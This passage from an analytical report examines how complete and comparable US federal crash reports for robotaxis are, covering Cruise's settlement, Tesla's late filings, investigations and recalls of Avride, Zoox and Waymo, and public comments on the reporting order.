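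| Main conditions | Plan for better crash reporting, regular reports on operations, quarterly meetings | Cooperation with investigations, a safety compliance programme, annual reports to the prosecutors |
| If Cruise broke the terms | Court enforcement and possible further penalties | Prosecution on the original charge |

NHTSA did not explain how it arrived at $1.5 million. At the current maximum daily penalty of $27,874, two reports left uncorrected for 31 and 23 days would together incur about $1.5 million in penalties, though the match may be a coincidence. The settlement also released Cruise from civil penalties over every other report it had filed under the Order up to that date.

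The conditions covered more than crash reports. Every 90 days, Cruise had to give NHTSA its number of vehicles and miles driven in each zip code, and state whether the cars had a safety operator aboard. The Order does not collect these figures, which are needed to calculate crash rates. Cruise also had to list its software updates and known traffic violations, and explain which safety measures would lead it to expand or cut back its service. Its plan for better reporting had to promote "objective reporting" that presented the facts in a way that described the ADS's role.

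NHTSA got little use out of these conditions. The first report on operations was due within 60 days, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added detail to four, all about low-speed crashes without a severe injury. Jang linked 149 crashes that both Cruise and General Motors had reported, so the five crashes with deficient reports were probably a small share of Cruise's total. But Cruise did the review itself, and the settlement does not mention any independent check of the reports Cruise left unchanged.

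The consequences in California were more severe for Cruise's business. Newsday reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without human drivers, and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. The California Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500 over allegations that it had covered up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

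### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla on 19 August 2025 over the timing of its crash reports (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). According to the opening notice (NHTSA, 2025), Tesla had filed numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and the rest on a rolling basis. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

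The audit shows that a company with detailed vehicle data can miss crashes for months. It is not evidence that Tesla's robotaxi reports were late, because it concerns crashes involving driver-assistance technology (Claims Journal, 2025).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports that the agency suspected were late. The list contains four runs of seven consecutive report numbers, as batch filing would produce. For each report, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash and why the report took so long.

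The answer may depend on what counts as receiving information. Suppose a car sends Tesla a crash signal in January, but a fault in Tesla's software keeps anyone from seeing it until August. Tesla could argue that it had notice only in August and reported on time. NHTSA could answer that the Order covers information from any internal source, in any form, and that the signal had been on Tesla's systems since January. In its letter, NHTSA asks both when Tesla received notice and, for reports that came out of an internal data review, when an employee first learned of the crash.

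NHTSA sent a revised letter on 10 October with a later deadline and several changes. The September letter had mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged, and that Tesla might not have reported them. It had asked for a list of any such crashes. The October letter replaced this request with a question about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when the company's own data do not support them.

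That question matters because the Order's definition of notice includes unverified allegations that a crash happened, or that someone died or went to hospital, but doesn't mention allegations that the automated system was on. If a driver blames Autopilot and Tesla's data show that it was off, Tesla could argue that it has nothing to report. NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned of from a newspaper article. According to the article's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver.

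The revised letter also shows that Tesla learned of crashes it reported late through sources including a data privacy request, an employee's spoken report, an engineering review and the NTSB. Faulty communication modules in some cars may have kept Tesla from learning of other crashes. Tesla had also begun searching "older data" for reportable crashes that its systems had failed to identify, and NHTSA asked whether it had finished. The agency has not published an answer, so Tesla's Level 2 totals for earlier years may be too low.

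Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day it was due, and asked NHTSA to keep the information it had marked confidential "in perpetuity", partly because "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the company's brand. NHTSA does not appear to have published the audit's results.

### Checks against other records

The best test of completeness would be to take an outside list of robotaxi crashes and look for each one in the federal file. Nobody appears to have published a match rate from such a test.

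California has the most promising list to check the federal reports against. Since 2014 it has required companies testing automated vehicles to file a collision report, Form OL316, for any injury or property damage, however small. Until June 2025, a test crash in California with the ADS engaged should normally have appeared in both the state and federal records. Since then, a light bump from another car can require a report to the state but not to NHTSA, so a missing federal report no longer shows a breach.

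*Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) combined California's crash reports with NHTSA's for a different purpose. The California reports ran from 2014 to March 2023, and the state supplies them as PDFs whose layout varies by year. The researchers extracted the data with a PDF reader and ChatGPT 3.5, then matched the fields to NHTSA's format. This creates a larger dataset, but it doesn't show whether a crash in one source is missing from the other.

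California's utilities commission also collects data from companies that carry passengers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined the commission's quarterly figures with the federal file to study Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. The commission published mileage for both its pilot and deployment permits, but crashes only for the deployment permit. The study therefore calculated Cruise's pilot crashes by taking all its driverless crashes in the city from the federal file and subtracting the deployment crashes.

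This subtraction works only if the federal file is complete. Suppose Cruise had 50 driverless crashes, 30 of them under its deployment permit. The other 20 were pilot crashes. If Cruise had failed to report five of the 50 to NHTSA, subtraction would give 15, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

Police records could reveal serious crashes that operators failed to report, but not most minor ones, which nobody reports to the police. Teoh and colleagues used police files to count human drivers' crashes but did not check them for individual robotaxi crashes. They assumed that operators had no unreported fatal crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, because the media would have covered one heavily. That assumption is reasonable for fatal crashes but not for crashes that cause lesser injuries, such as a broken wrist.

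Outsiders would struggle to match most reports to police files because the public versions omit the day and street of the crash. Waymo's reports are the easiest to check because the company publishes dates and locations itself. NHTSA has the complete details for every operator and could do the matching.

Insurance claims are a useful check because the injured person usually starts them, not the operator. Waymo and Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and Waymo's crash reports also show far fewer injuries. If Waymo were leaving out many injury crashes, the claims should have shown a much smaller gap between Waymo and human drivers. But this check compares only one company's totals and would not detect a few missing reports.

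Reports by two companies about the same crash used to provide another check. Jang found that the file's code for linking these reports had missed only five pairs among 2,668 crashes, or 0.19 per cent. Besides the Cruise and General Motors pairs, it linked reports by Waymo and Transdev, Waymo's contractor for test drivers, on 139 crashes. Readers could see when one company's report mentioned an injury and the other's did not. The check was never fully independent, because one company in each pair owned or worked for the other. Since June 2025, only one company normally has to report each crash.

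Journalists have made the most direct comparisons with other records, though mainly for private Teslas. Lambert matches Tesla's redacted reports of fatal crashes to local news stories. The reports give the city, month, vehicle, road and speed, and the time of the crash in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Lambert converts the time to local time and compares it with the time the police gave.

Matching on time of day makes a false match fairly unlikely. If crashes are spread evenly over the day, another fatal Tesla crash in the same city and month would have about a one in 70 chance of falling within ten minutes of the reported time.

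Lambert's method can reveal what a redacted report is about, but it cannot identify crashes that Tesla didn't report because it starts from the reports Tesla filed. NHTSA instead started from the newspaper article and asked Tesla about it.

### The dispute over independent verification

When NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to continue collecting the reports, two commenters, Robo Shepherd and The Box Commons, suggested independent or additional verification. The transport departments of Virginia and Texas, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and Consumer Reports also commented on the published data. Comments in this group raised redactions and the difficulty of checking whether the reports were accurate and complete.

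There is a strong case for verifying the reports, because an operator writes the account of its own crash, and a frank account could lead to a recall or the loss of its permit. Cruise's reports were misleading for a month about a crash that regulators were already examining closely, so errors in reports of ordinary crashes could easily last longer. Outsiders cannot check much, and NHTSA may not share confidential material even with state governments.

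In its notice of May 2026, NHTSA declined to require verification, arguing that checking each report first would delay important information and increase the burden on companies. The agency also considered some ideas, such as tamper-proof digital records, to be outside the scope of a reporting rule. It described the reports as "only one source of information" about defects and said that it reviews police reports, media reports and consumer complaints to make sure companies report the crashes they should. The notice does not include the number of unreported crashes it has found this way.

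NHTSA's argument about speed is convincing for checks before a company files, but it doesn't rule out checking a random sample of reports against police records or vehicle data months later. Those checks would take resources, but they wouldn't delay any report, and they would give an error rate for each operator.

The agency checks some reports after they arrive. A letter from Tesla shows that on 2 December 2025 the agency asked the company for data on 22 incidents reported under the Order. But investigators presumably choose crashes that concern them, so errors in those reports would be weak evidence of how accurate the rest are.

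NHTSA also has other sources, at least for some defects. In its investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws, it cited 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the Order. Unlike reports under the Order, complaints can cover a car that runs a red light and hits nothing. Complaints are less useful for checking robotaxis, because a passenger may not know what the car did wrong and the operator holds nearly all the data.

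NHTSA's policy could also weaken state crash reports, one of the few outside checks on the federal data. When some commenters pointed out that states have their own reporting rules, the agency replied that it wants to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws and encourages states to align their requirements with the federal ones where the two overlap. This would save companies work, but if California adopted the federal thresholds or dropped its own form, researchers would lose a separate record of the minor crashes that companies no longer report to NHTSA.

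## What regulators did with the reports: investigations and recalls

NHTSA collects crash reports to find safety defects, and the reports have led it to some. Since 2024 they have prompted or contributed to investigations of Zoox, Waymo and Avride, and all three companies then recalled software. But in the same period robotaxis also drove dangerously in ways that no crash report described, because the cars didn't hit anything.

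### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) checks the reports for signs of defects. If a crash suggests one, ODI can ask the company for more information, such as video or vehicle data. NHTSA receives thousands of ADS reports a year but opens only a few investigations of robotaxi companies, so nearly all reports presumably go no further than this.

If the staff suspect a defect, they open a preliminary evaluation. They publish a short record of their reasons and send the company an information request, a letter of detailed questions with a deadline. Next comes an engineering analysis, in which investigators study the suspected defect in more technical depth. None of the robotaxi companies' recalls described below followed an engineering analysis, but an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance reached that stage in March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD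 Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system detects that poor visibility has impaired it and warns the driver.

A recall can come at any stage. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) explains that a manufacturer files a recall report after determining that its product has a safety defect. The agency can order a recall if a company refuses, but it rarely has to. It can also close an investigation without a recall, which does not clear the company. When NHTSA closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that brings a parked car to its owner, it wrote that closing "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" (quoted in Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA*, 2026). The agency can open a recall query if a recall doesn't seem to have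 worked.

NHTSA records what prompted each investigation. The table shows what it recorded for four investigations of robotaxi companies ("SGO" is the agency's abbreviation for the Order). The Zoox vehicle count is the one NHTSA gave when it closed the case.

| Opened | Company and subject | Prompted by | Incidents at opening | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 | Zoox, sudden braking | "SGO Review" | 2 crashes | 258 |
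| 13 May 2024 | Waymo, collisions with objects and possible traffic violations | "Incident reports" | 22, including 17 crashes | 444 |
| 17 October 2025 | Waymo, stopped school buses | "Media Reports" | 1, no crash | 2,000 |
| 6 May 2026 | Avride, lane changes and obstacles | "SGO 2021-01 crash reports" | 16 crashes | 200 |

### Avride's lane changes

The Avride investigation is the clearest case of the Order working as intended. NHTSA's opening record, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and no other evidence except video of them. It lists 18 entries from the public file, but three are versions of the same report.

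ODI's staff watched the video of every crash. In some, the Avride car changed lanes into a vehicle beside it or into that vehicle's path. In others, it failed to slow for a slow or stopped vehicle ahead, or for one moving into its lane. Some cars hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA wrote that the driving might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" and break traffic laws. Many of the crashes happened in Dallas, where Avride had been carrying the public through Uber's app since 3 December 2025.

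None of the crashes would have attracted much attention alone, but 16 from about 200 cars within five months were enough to show a pattern. Together they caused property damage and one alleged minor injury, which is doubtful. In what appears to be the report of that injury, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, an Avride car scraped the open door of a parked pickup. Nobody mentioned an injury at the scene. The other party's insurer told Avride of one in January 2026, but Avride wrote that it never received any documentation.

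Avride responded that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record, but outsiders could not check this without the mileage. The company also said it had already updated its cars in response to the crashes (Alvarez, 2026, *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes*). Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) supports this for the lane changes. The company released three updates between 5 January and 26 March and finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened the evaluation.

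NHTSA sent its information request on 26 June. Avride puts the number of incidents at 21, so the agency may have added five since opening the case. Avride reviewed the crashes along with records of near misses and system disengagements, neither of which the Order requires companies to report. It replied to NHTSA on 7 August, its Safety Board decided on a recall on 13 August, and the company filed the recall for 223 vehicles on 19 August.

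Avride wrote that its software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The car might veer or merge without leaving a safe gap, too suddenly for the operator in the driver's seat to correct it. This helps to explain why a fleet with a trained operator in every car had so many crashes of this kind. It is also a reason not to assume that safety monitors prevent most of the crashes the software would otherwise cause.

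The recall covers only the lane changes and swerves. Avride's description of the defect does not mention the failures to slow or the collisions with stationary objects, which NHTSA also raised in May. A further update warns the operator of an impending sideways collision. All the cars were to be updated by 31 August, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026).

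### Zoox's braking and Waymo's chains

NHTSA opened the Zoox evaluation after only two reports. In each, a motorcyclist suffered minor injuries after running into the back of a Toyota Highlander that Zoox's software had braked suddenly. The agency wanted to know why the cars had braked, regardless of who was legally at fault. It noted in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* that both cars had been responding to another road user.

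Zoox gave investigators data on hard braking by its software, which they could search for unreported events. The investigators concluded that the system had contributed to four collisions, according to the record that closed the case, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox had reported three of the four under the Order. The other was not reportable, though NHTSA did not explain why.

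Zoox found two faults in its software. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the software could react too cautiously and brake too hard when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near a crosswalk. The software could also wrongly anticipate a collision and brake when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind, which made a collision more likely. Zoox recalled the software in all 258 vehicles on 13 March 2025. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March, after Zoox presented data showing that an update had resolved the hard braking.

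NHTSA's evaluation of Waymo, opened three days after its evaluation of Zoox, drew on more than the crash reports required by the Order. Waymo had reported the collisions to the agency, but investigators found publicly available reports of other incidents, such as cars driving in the opposing lane or entering construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). The number of reports grew greatly once investigators could question the company. By the end they had 367, of which only 109 involved crashes and one an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

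Part of the case concerned collisions with chains and gates. On 23 May 2024 NHTSA asked Waymo about seven of them, the earliest in December 2022, none of which had injured anyone. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its safety staff had already identified the weakness and were working on it when NHTSA asked. Waymo told NHTSA of nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024. A software release that "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions reached the whole fleet by 26 December, and the company recalled the older software in 1,212 vehicles the following May.

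NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. It cited the chain recall and an earlier recall made after a Waymo hit a utility pole, as The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported.

These cases show that the reports can lead NHTSA to real defects, but it is harder to tell how much sooner the companies fixed them as a result. Avride had installed its main fix before NHTSA opened its evaluation, and Waymo says it was already working on one. Zoox finished installing its fix six months after NHTSA opened the case, so the agency's questions may have sped up that work. NHTSA could also have opened the Waymo evaluation earlier, since it did so about 17 months after the first chain or gate collision on its list.

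### Recalls that come after the repair

In an ordinary car recall, the manufacturer asks owners to bring their cars in for repair. Robotaxi companies own their fleets and can update the software themselves, so they have often finished the repair by the time they file a recall. Zoox filed 126 days after its fix had reached every affected car. The gap was 137 days for Waymo's recall over the chains and 114 days for Avride's over its lane changes.

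The recall still puts the company's account of the defect on the public record. It also brings obligations, such as the eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones that NHTSA told Avride to file. Once a company has stated that a particular update fixes a particular defect, the agency can hold it to that statement, as it did with Waymo over school buses.

### Dangerous driving that hits nothing

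On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta, with nobody in the driver's seat, approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down its other side. No crash occurred, so Waymo did not have to report the incident under the Order. NHTSA learned of it from a media report. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that WXIA, an Atlanta television station, broadcast video of the incident.

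In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA then wrote that the likelihood of earlier incidents of this kind was "high" because Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. School districts soon supplied evidence of violations. Austin's documented 19, including one in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

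Waymo traced the problem to two pieces of software that worked badly together. One makes its cars avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other, a release in August 2025, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The company installed a fix on all affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

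But the violations continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot work out whether the rate per mile fell. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but a citation depends on somebody catching the car, so this is weaker evidence than a count of the events in Waymo's own logs would be.

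Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported that the NTSB traced one in Austin to a remote assistance error that allowed the car to pass the bus. A change to the driving software alone would not prevent such human errors.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. He described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or did not respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and asked developers to meet the agency by the end of the month to discuss solutions.

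The letter did not name any company or incident, and NHTSA did not say how it had learned of the incidents behind it, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Crash reports are an unlikely source for most of them, because a car could block an ambulance, and a patient could die as a result, without producing an entry in the public file. Local media in Texas had reported in May that a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas, and videos reportedly showed Waymo cars blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene.

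Sometimes the company finds the problem itself. On 20 April 2026, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six events from that month in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Seven more events followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

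NHTSA therefore depends on television stations, school districts, bystanders with phones and the operators' own monitoring to learn about driving that does not lead to a crash. These sources work best where robotaxis are common and people are already watching them. If a car ran a red light on an empty street at four in the morning, only the operator's monitoring could catch it. NHTSA could learn much more if the Order also covered traffic violations and near misses, but it has declined to add near misses.

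### Why investigations do not rank operators

Waymo has the longest list of investigations and recalls in these records. NHTSA has opened at least four inquiries into its driving since 2024, including the recall query and an evaluation in January 2026 after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The construction-zone recall was the company's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and Waymo issued two more in November.

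Waymo has also driven far more than anyone else, so each of its faults has had more chances to appear in a crash. Its fleet had 16 known collisions with chains and gates up to December 2024, over about 50 million miles without a driver, or roughly one for every three million miles. The table gives the number of such collisions another company could expect if its software had exactly the same weakness, calculated with the Poisson method from the section on crashes per mile.

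| Miles driven | Expected collisions | Chance of none | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.3 | 73% | Almost nil |
| 3 million | 1 | 38% | About 1 in 15,000 |
| 22 million | 7 | 0.1% | 55% |

NHTSA cited seven incidents when it first wrote to Waymo about chains and gates. At its weekly mileage in the spring of 2026, Waymo's fleet would cover 22 million miles in under six weeks. A company with software no better than Waymo's but only three million miles of driving might have hit one chain or none. Its record would look cleaner than Waymo's, and NHTSA would have no pattern to investigate.

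NHTSA can investigate even a small fleet if its faults are frequent or serious enough. Avride, for example, had only about 200 cars. NHTSA opened the Zoox case on two reports and the Santa Monica case on a single crash, in which a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo told investigators about that crash on the day it happened, 23 January, and filed its report under the Order on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). No fixed number of reports triggers an evaluation, so two operators with equal counts could be treated differently because one crash happened outside a school.

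The number of vehicles in a recall is no better a measure. An operator generally runs the same software across its fleet, so a single fault can affect every car. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 17 times as many vehicles as Avride's lane-change recall mainly because Waymo has a bigger fleet.

Recalls also depend on how hard a company looks for its own faults and how readily it calls them defects. Waymo found the construction-zone problem by reviewing its own events, which did not have to be crashes. A rival that did not review such events would file no recall until a journalist or regulator noticed the problem, and until then it would have fewer recalls on record.

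## Proposals to make the reports comparable

In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on the Order, and several organisations proposed changes that would let readers compare operators. The law requires public comment before the White House budget office can renew its approval of the Order's paperwork, which NHTSA was seeking. Eleven people and organisations sent 14 comments. No robotaxi company commented under its own name. Most of the comments supported the Order, but some asked for it to collect more information and others less. NHTSA replied in May that it would keep the Order as it was.

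### Requests for mileage

IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make companies report their fleets' mileage every month, by location. For its own study, the institute had only Waymo's mileage.

The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) proposed collecting monthly miles and hours of operation for each state or locality, divided by class of road where possible and by whether the ADS was engaged. Hours would help to account for crashes into stopped cars. Virginia asked for this data only from commercial ADS operators, reasoning that they own their fleets and already track miles and hours, whereas carmakers know much less about how private owners use their cars.

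Waymo supports the institute's recommendations. It said in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* that more high-quality data was "fundamental for building public trust". Waymo already publishes its miles by city, so a requirement to do so would add little work for it and mainly burden its rivals.

The most elaborate plan, Marsh's *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (2026), came from the head of a company called Robo Shepherd. It would express each company's record as miles per safety incident, with a separate figure for each combination of four classes of road network, from fixed shuttle routes to all public roads, and three classes of weather, 12 in all. An airport shuttle would then never share a class with a robotaxi that drives on freeways in snow. Marsh wanted "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and NHTSA later used the same phrase when it declined to provide them.

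The plan would count only incidents that the automated system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated, and each company would presumably make that judgement about its own cars. Two companies whose cars drove equally well could therefore publish different figures if one judged itself more leniently. The "miles per event" format is also easy to misread. Marsh wrote that a lower figure for miles per false stop would mean fewer unnecessary stops, when it would mean more.

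### Which crashes to collect, and how to describe them

IIHS wanted the Order's files to resemble NHTSA's two main crash databases, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which covers fatal crashes, and the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. It considered data good if a researcher could download the latest file, run a program and get usable results. Duplicate records and trivial contacts now make that impossible.

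For injuries, the institute proposed KABCO, the scale US police use. It runs from K for a death, through A, B and C for progressively less severe injuries, to O for none. The Order's own levels look similar, but IIHS could not tell whether they followed the same guidance. Adopting KABCO would make the categories match, but police and operators would still rate injuries from different information. A police officer normally judges an injury at the scene, while an operator must report the highest severity anyone alleges, sometimes months later.

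Several of the institute's smaller requests would remove guesswork for anyone who reads the files:

- a code for the type of damage, because "minor damage" in a narrative seemed to mean a scratched bumper in one report and a broken rear windscreen in another
- the exact level of automation in use immediately before impact
- separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance
- a marker showing whether the company filed under Request No. 1 or Request No. 2
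- one up-to-date record for each crash

Reporting the level of automation at impact would have shown who was driving in Tesla's remote-operator crashes. Tesla reported its system as engaged in all of them.

The commenters disagreed about minor crashes. IIHS suggested aligning the reporting criteria with what human drivers report to police, which would greatly reduce the number of reports, and using a shorter form for lesser crashes if investigators still wanted those reports. Virginia wanted NHTSA to again require companies to report the light bumps from behind that they stopped reporting in June 2025. It cited a 2021 study by N. J. Goodall, which found that other vehicles struck automated vehicles from behind at five times the national rate. An IIHS study found that driverless Waymo cars were struck from behind somewhat less often than human drivers. Both results can be true because Goodall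 used data from instrumented cars, which record light contacts, while IIHS counted only crashes that somebody would probably have reported to police.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents the agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, also objected to losing the minor crashes. It argued that an ADS that fails to avoid another driver's mistake may have a defect, and that many small failures can be an early sign of one. But it misstated the rule in its letter to NHTSA, saying that companies need to file a monthly report only if the damage exceeds $1,000 and the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or did the striking. Either condition is enough, so companies must still report a crash in which another vehicle rear-ends the ADS vehicle and causes $1,500 in damage.

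Reports of light bumps may help investigators find a car that brakes strangely, but they make crash rates harder to compare because fleets differ in how well they detect such bumps. IIHS proposed a marker on each record, which would let NHTSA collect these reports and let researchers leave them out.

The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) suggested giving priority to incidents in which an automated vehicle obstructs emergency services, public transport or trains, halts traffic, or has to be moved by somebody else. It also asked how NHTSA assesses automated vehicles that break basic traffic rules, for example by passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The Order covers these events only if a crash results.

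### Objections to secrecy

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported three more years of reporting. It cited a survey by the organisation in which 89 per cent of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. It also criticised carmakers that choose not to collect crash signals and called for a strong presumption that the details of a crash on a public road are not confidential.

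Virginia said that redacting the narrative often hides several fields at once, because companies answer other questions on the form with "other (see narrative)". Without the exact date and place, state engineers cannot match a report to a police record or tell what kind of junction the crash happened at. Virginia asked for unredacted copies of reports on crashes in the state, under restrictions like those that already protect its driver records. Texas questioned whether a company should be able to treat the fact that a car was outside its ODD as a business secret.

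### The carmakers' case for collecting less

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, opposed continuing the Order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, drop ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, exclude minor property damage from the definition of a crash, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds.

The Alliance's strongest argument is that NHTSA's estimate of the reporting work covers only the reports that companies file and leaves out the time carmakers spend checking crashes that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under the older early warning scheme. If each took 15 minutes to check, that would come to 4,500 hours a year, more than half of the 8,084 hours that NHTSA allows for all Level 2 reports and updates. The work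 will grow as driver assistance spreads. By the Alliance's figures, roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025 offered hands-on steering assistance with adaptive cruise control. This burden falls on makers of private cars and hardly affects robotaxi operators, which already monitor their own fleets.

The argument for a five-second limit is weaker. The Alliance took the figure from United Nations Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance, but wants to apply it to ADS as well. A crash just over five seconds after a safety monitor took over could then go unreported, even if the software had caused the problem. Two senators criticised Tesla for using the same limit in its own safety statistics.

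The Alliance also argued that a reporting system covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers comments before it decides. It said it would support a national repository with objective criteria, provided that states and cities could not require separate reports. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association has also proposed a national repository, but Axios reported that legislation in Congress had stalled.

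### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA answered the main proposals one by one.

| Proposal | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the definitions of "crash" and "notice" | No | They are broad, and companies have used them since 2021 |
| End Level 2 reporting | No | The reports have informed numerous investigations |
| Shorten the 30-second window | No, but NHTSA will consider it again when it writes the permanent rule | Handovers take time, and a change would make trends harder to follow |
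| Allow five business days for serious crashes | No | Companies can file early and update later |
| Collect mileage | No | It would change the Order's focus and burden, and NHTSA can ask for it in an investigation |
| Restore light bumps or add near misses | No | Minor crashes seldom lead to action, and near misses would add work |
| Divide crashes into detailed ODD classes | No | It would complicate the form unnecessarily |
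| Record congestion and signal timing | No | The burden would outweigh the value for finding defects |
| Give states unredacted reports | No | Federal law forbids sharing confidential material |
| Make the files easier to use for research | Perhaps | NHTSA will look at how it publishes the data |

Some of NHTSA's answers are sound. The agency already asks whether a car was inside its operational design domain, and its published recall records show how a company fixed a fault, which Marsh had wanted to track separately. But its answer on "notice" does not resolve Consumer Reports' objection. NHTSA pointed out that the definition covers information from any source, but this does not address a carmaker that has arranged to receive very little information.

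The proposal in the last row may matter most in the short term. NHTSA could merge duplicate records, keep its linking codes consistent and mark which request each report answers without asking companies for anything new. These changes would remove much of the data cleaning that researchers now do by hand, but they would not provide mileage data.

### What mileage reports would cost

NHTSA did not put a figure on the burden of mileage reports, but its other estimates make that possible. It expects 67 companies a year to report ADS crashes and allows two hours for each crash report, shared among an engineer, a lawyer and two managers, at an average labour cost of $126.29 an hour. If a monthly mileage report took as long:

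67 companies × 12 months × 2 hours = 1,608 hours

1,608 hours × $126.29 = about $203,000 a year

At two hours a report, reporting mileage would cost each company about $3,000 and add 8 per cent to the 19,208 hours that NHTSA expects the Order to take. Companies would also have to write software to sort miles by city and driving mode. Texas warned that two hours may be too little for small firms. Even at eight hours a report, the total would be 6,432 hours and about $812,000, shared among 67 companies that include Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla. The cost might well be lower than either estimate, because many of the companies run few cars. Cruise's 2024 settlement required it to give NHTSA its miles by zip code every 90 days, so the agency has already treated such data as something an operator can provide.

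The existing reporting burden also looks smaller than NHTSA's estimate. The agency expects 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 between 16 June and the end of 2025, or about 950 a year. Fleets have grown since then, but even if the annual number tripled, companies would spend about 5,150 fewer hours on ADS crash reports than NHTSA assumes, more than three times the hours needed to report monthly mileage. Using the reported total instead of NHTSA's forecast also raises Tesla's share of all ADS crashes from 0.6 per cent to nearer 4 per cent, though this share is still a poor measure of safety.

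NHTSA's other objection, that collecting mileage would change the Order's focus, is more serious. Investigators can see from a single narrative that a car hit a chain, and they can ask for mileage once they open a case, but mileage would also help them decide which cases to open. Suppose one company reports ten collisions with parked trailers in 20 million miles and another reports three in 500,000. The second company's fleet hits trailers 12 times as often per mile, even though the first company reported more collisions. Mileage would serve the purpose of an early warning by helping NHTSA notice the second company sooner.

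### What comparisons mileage would allow

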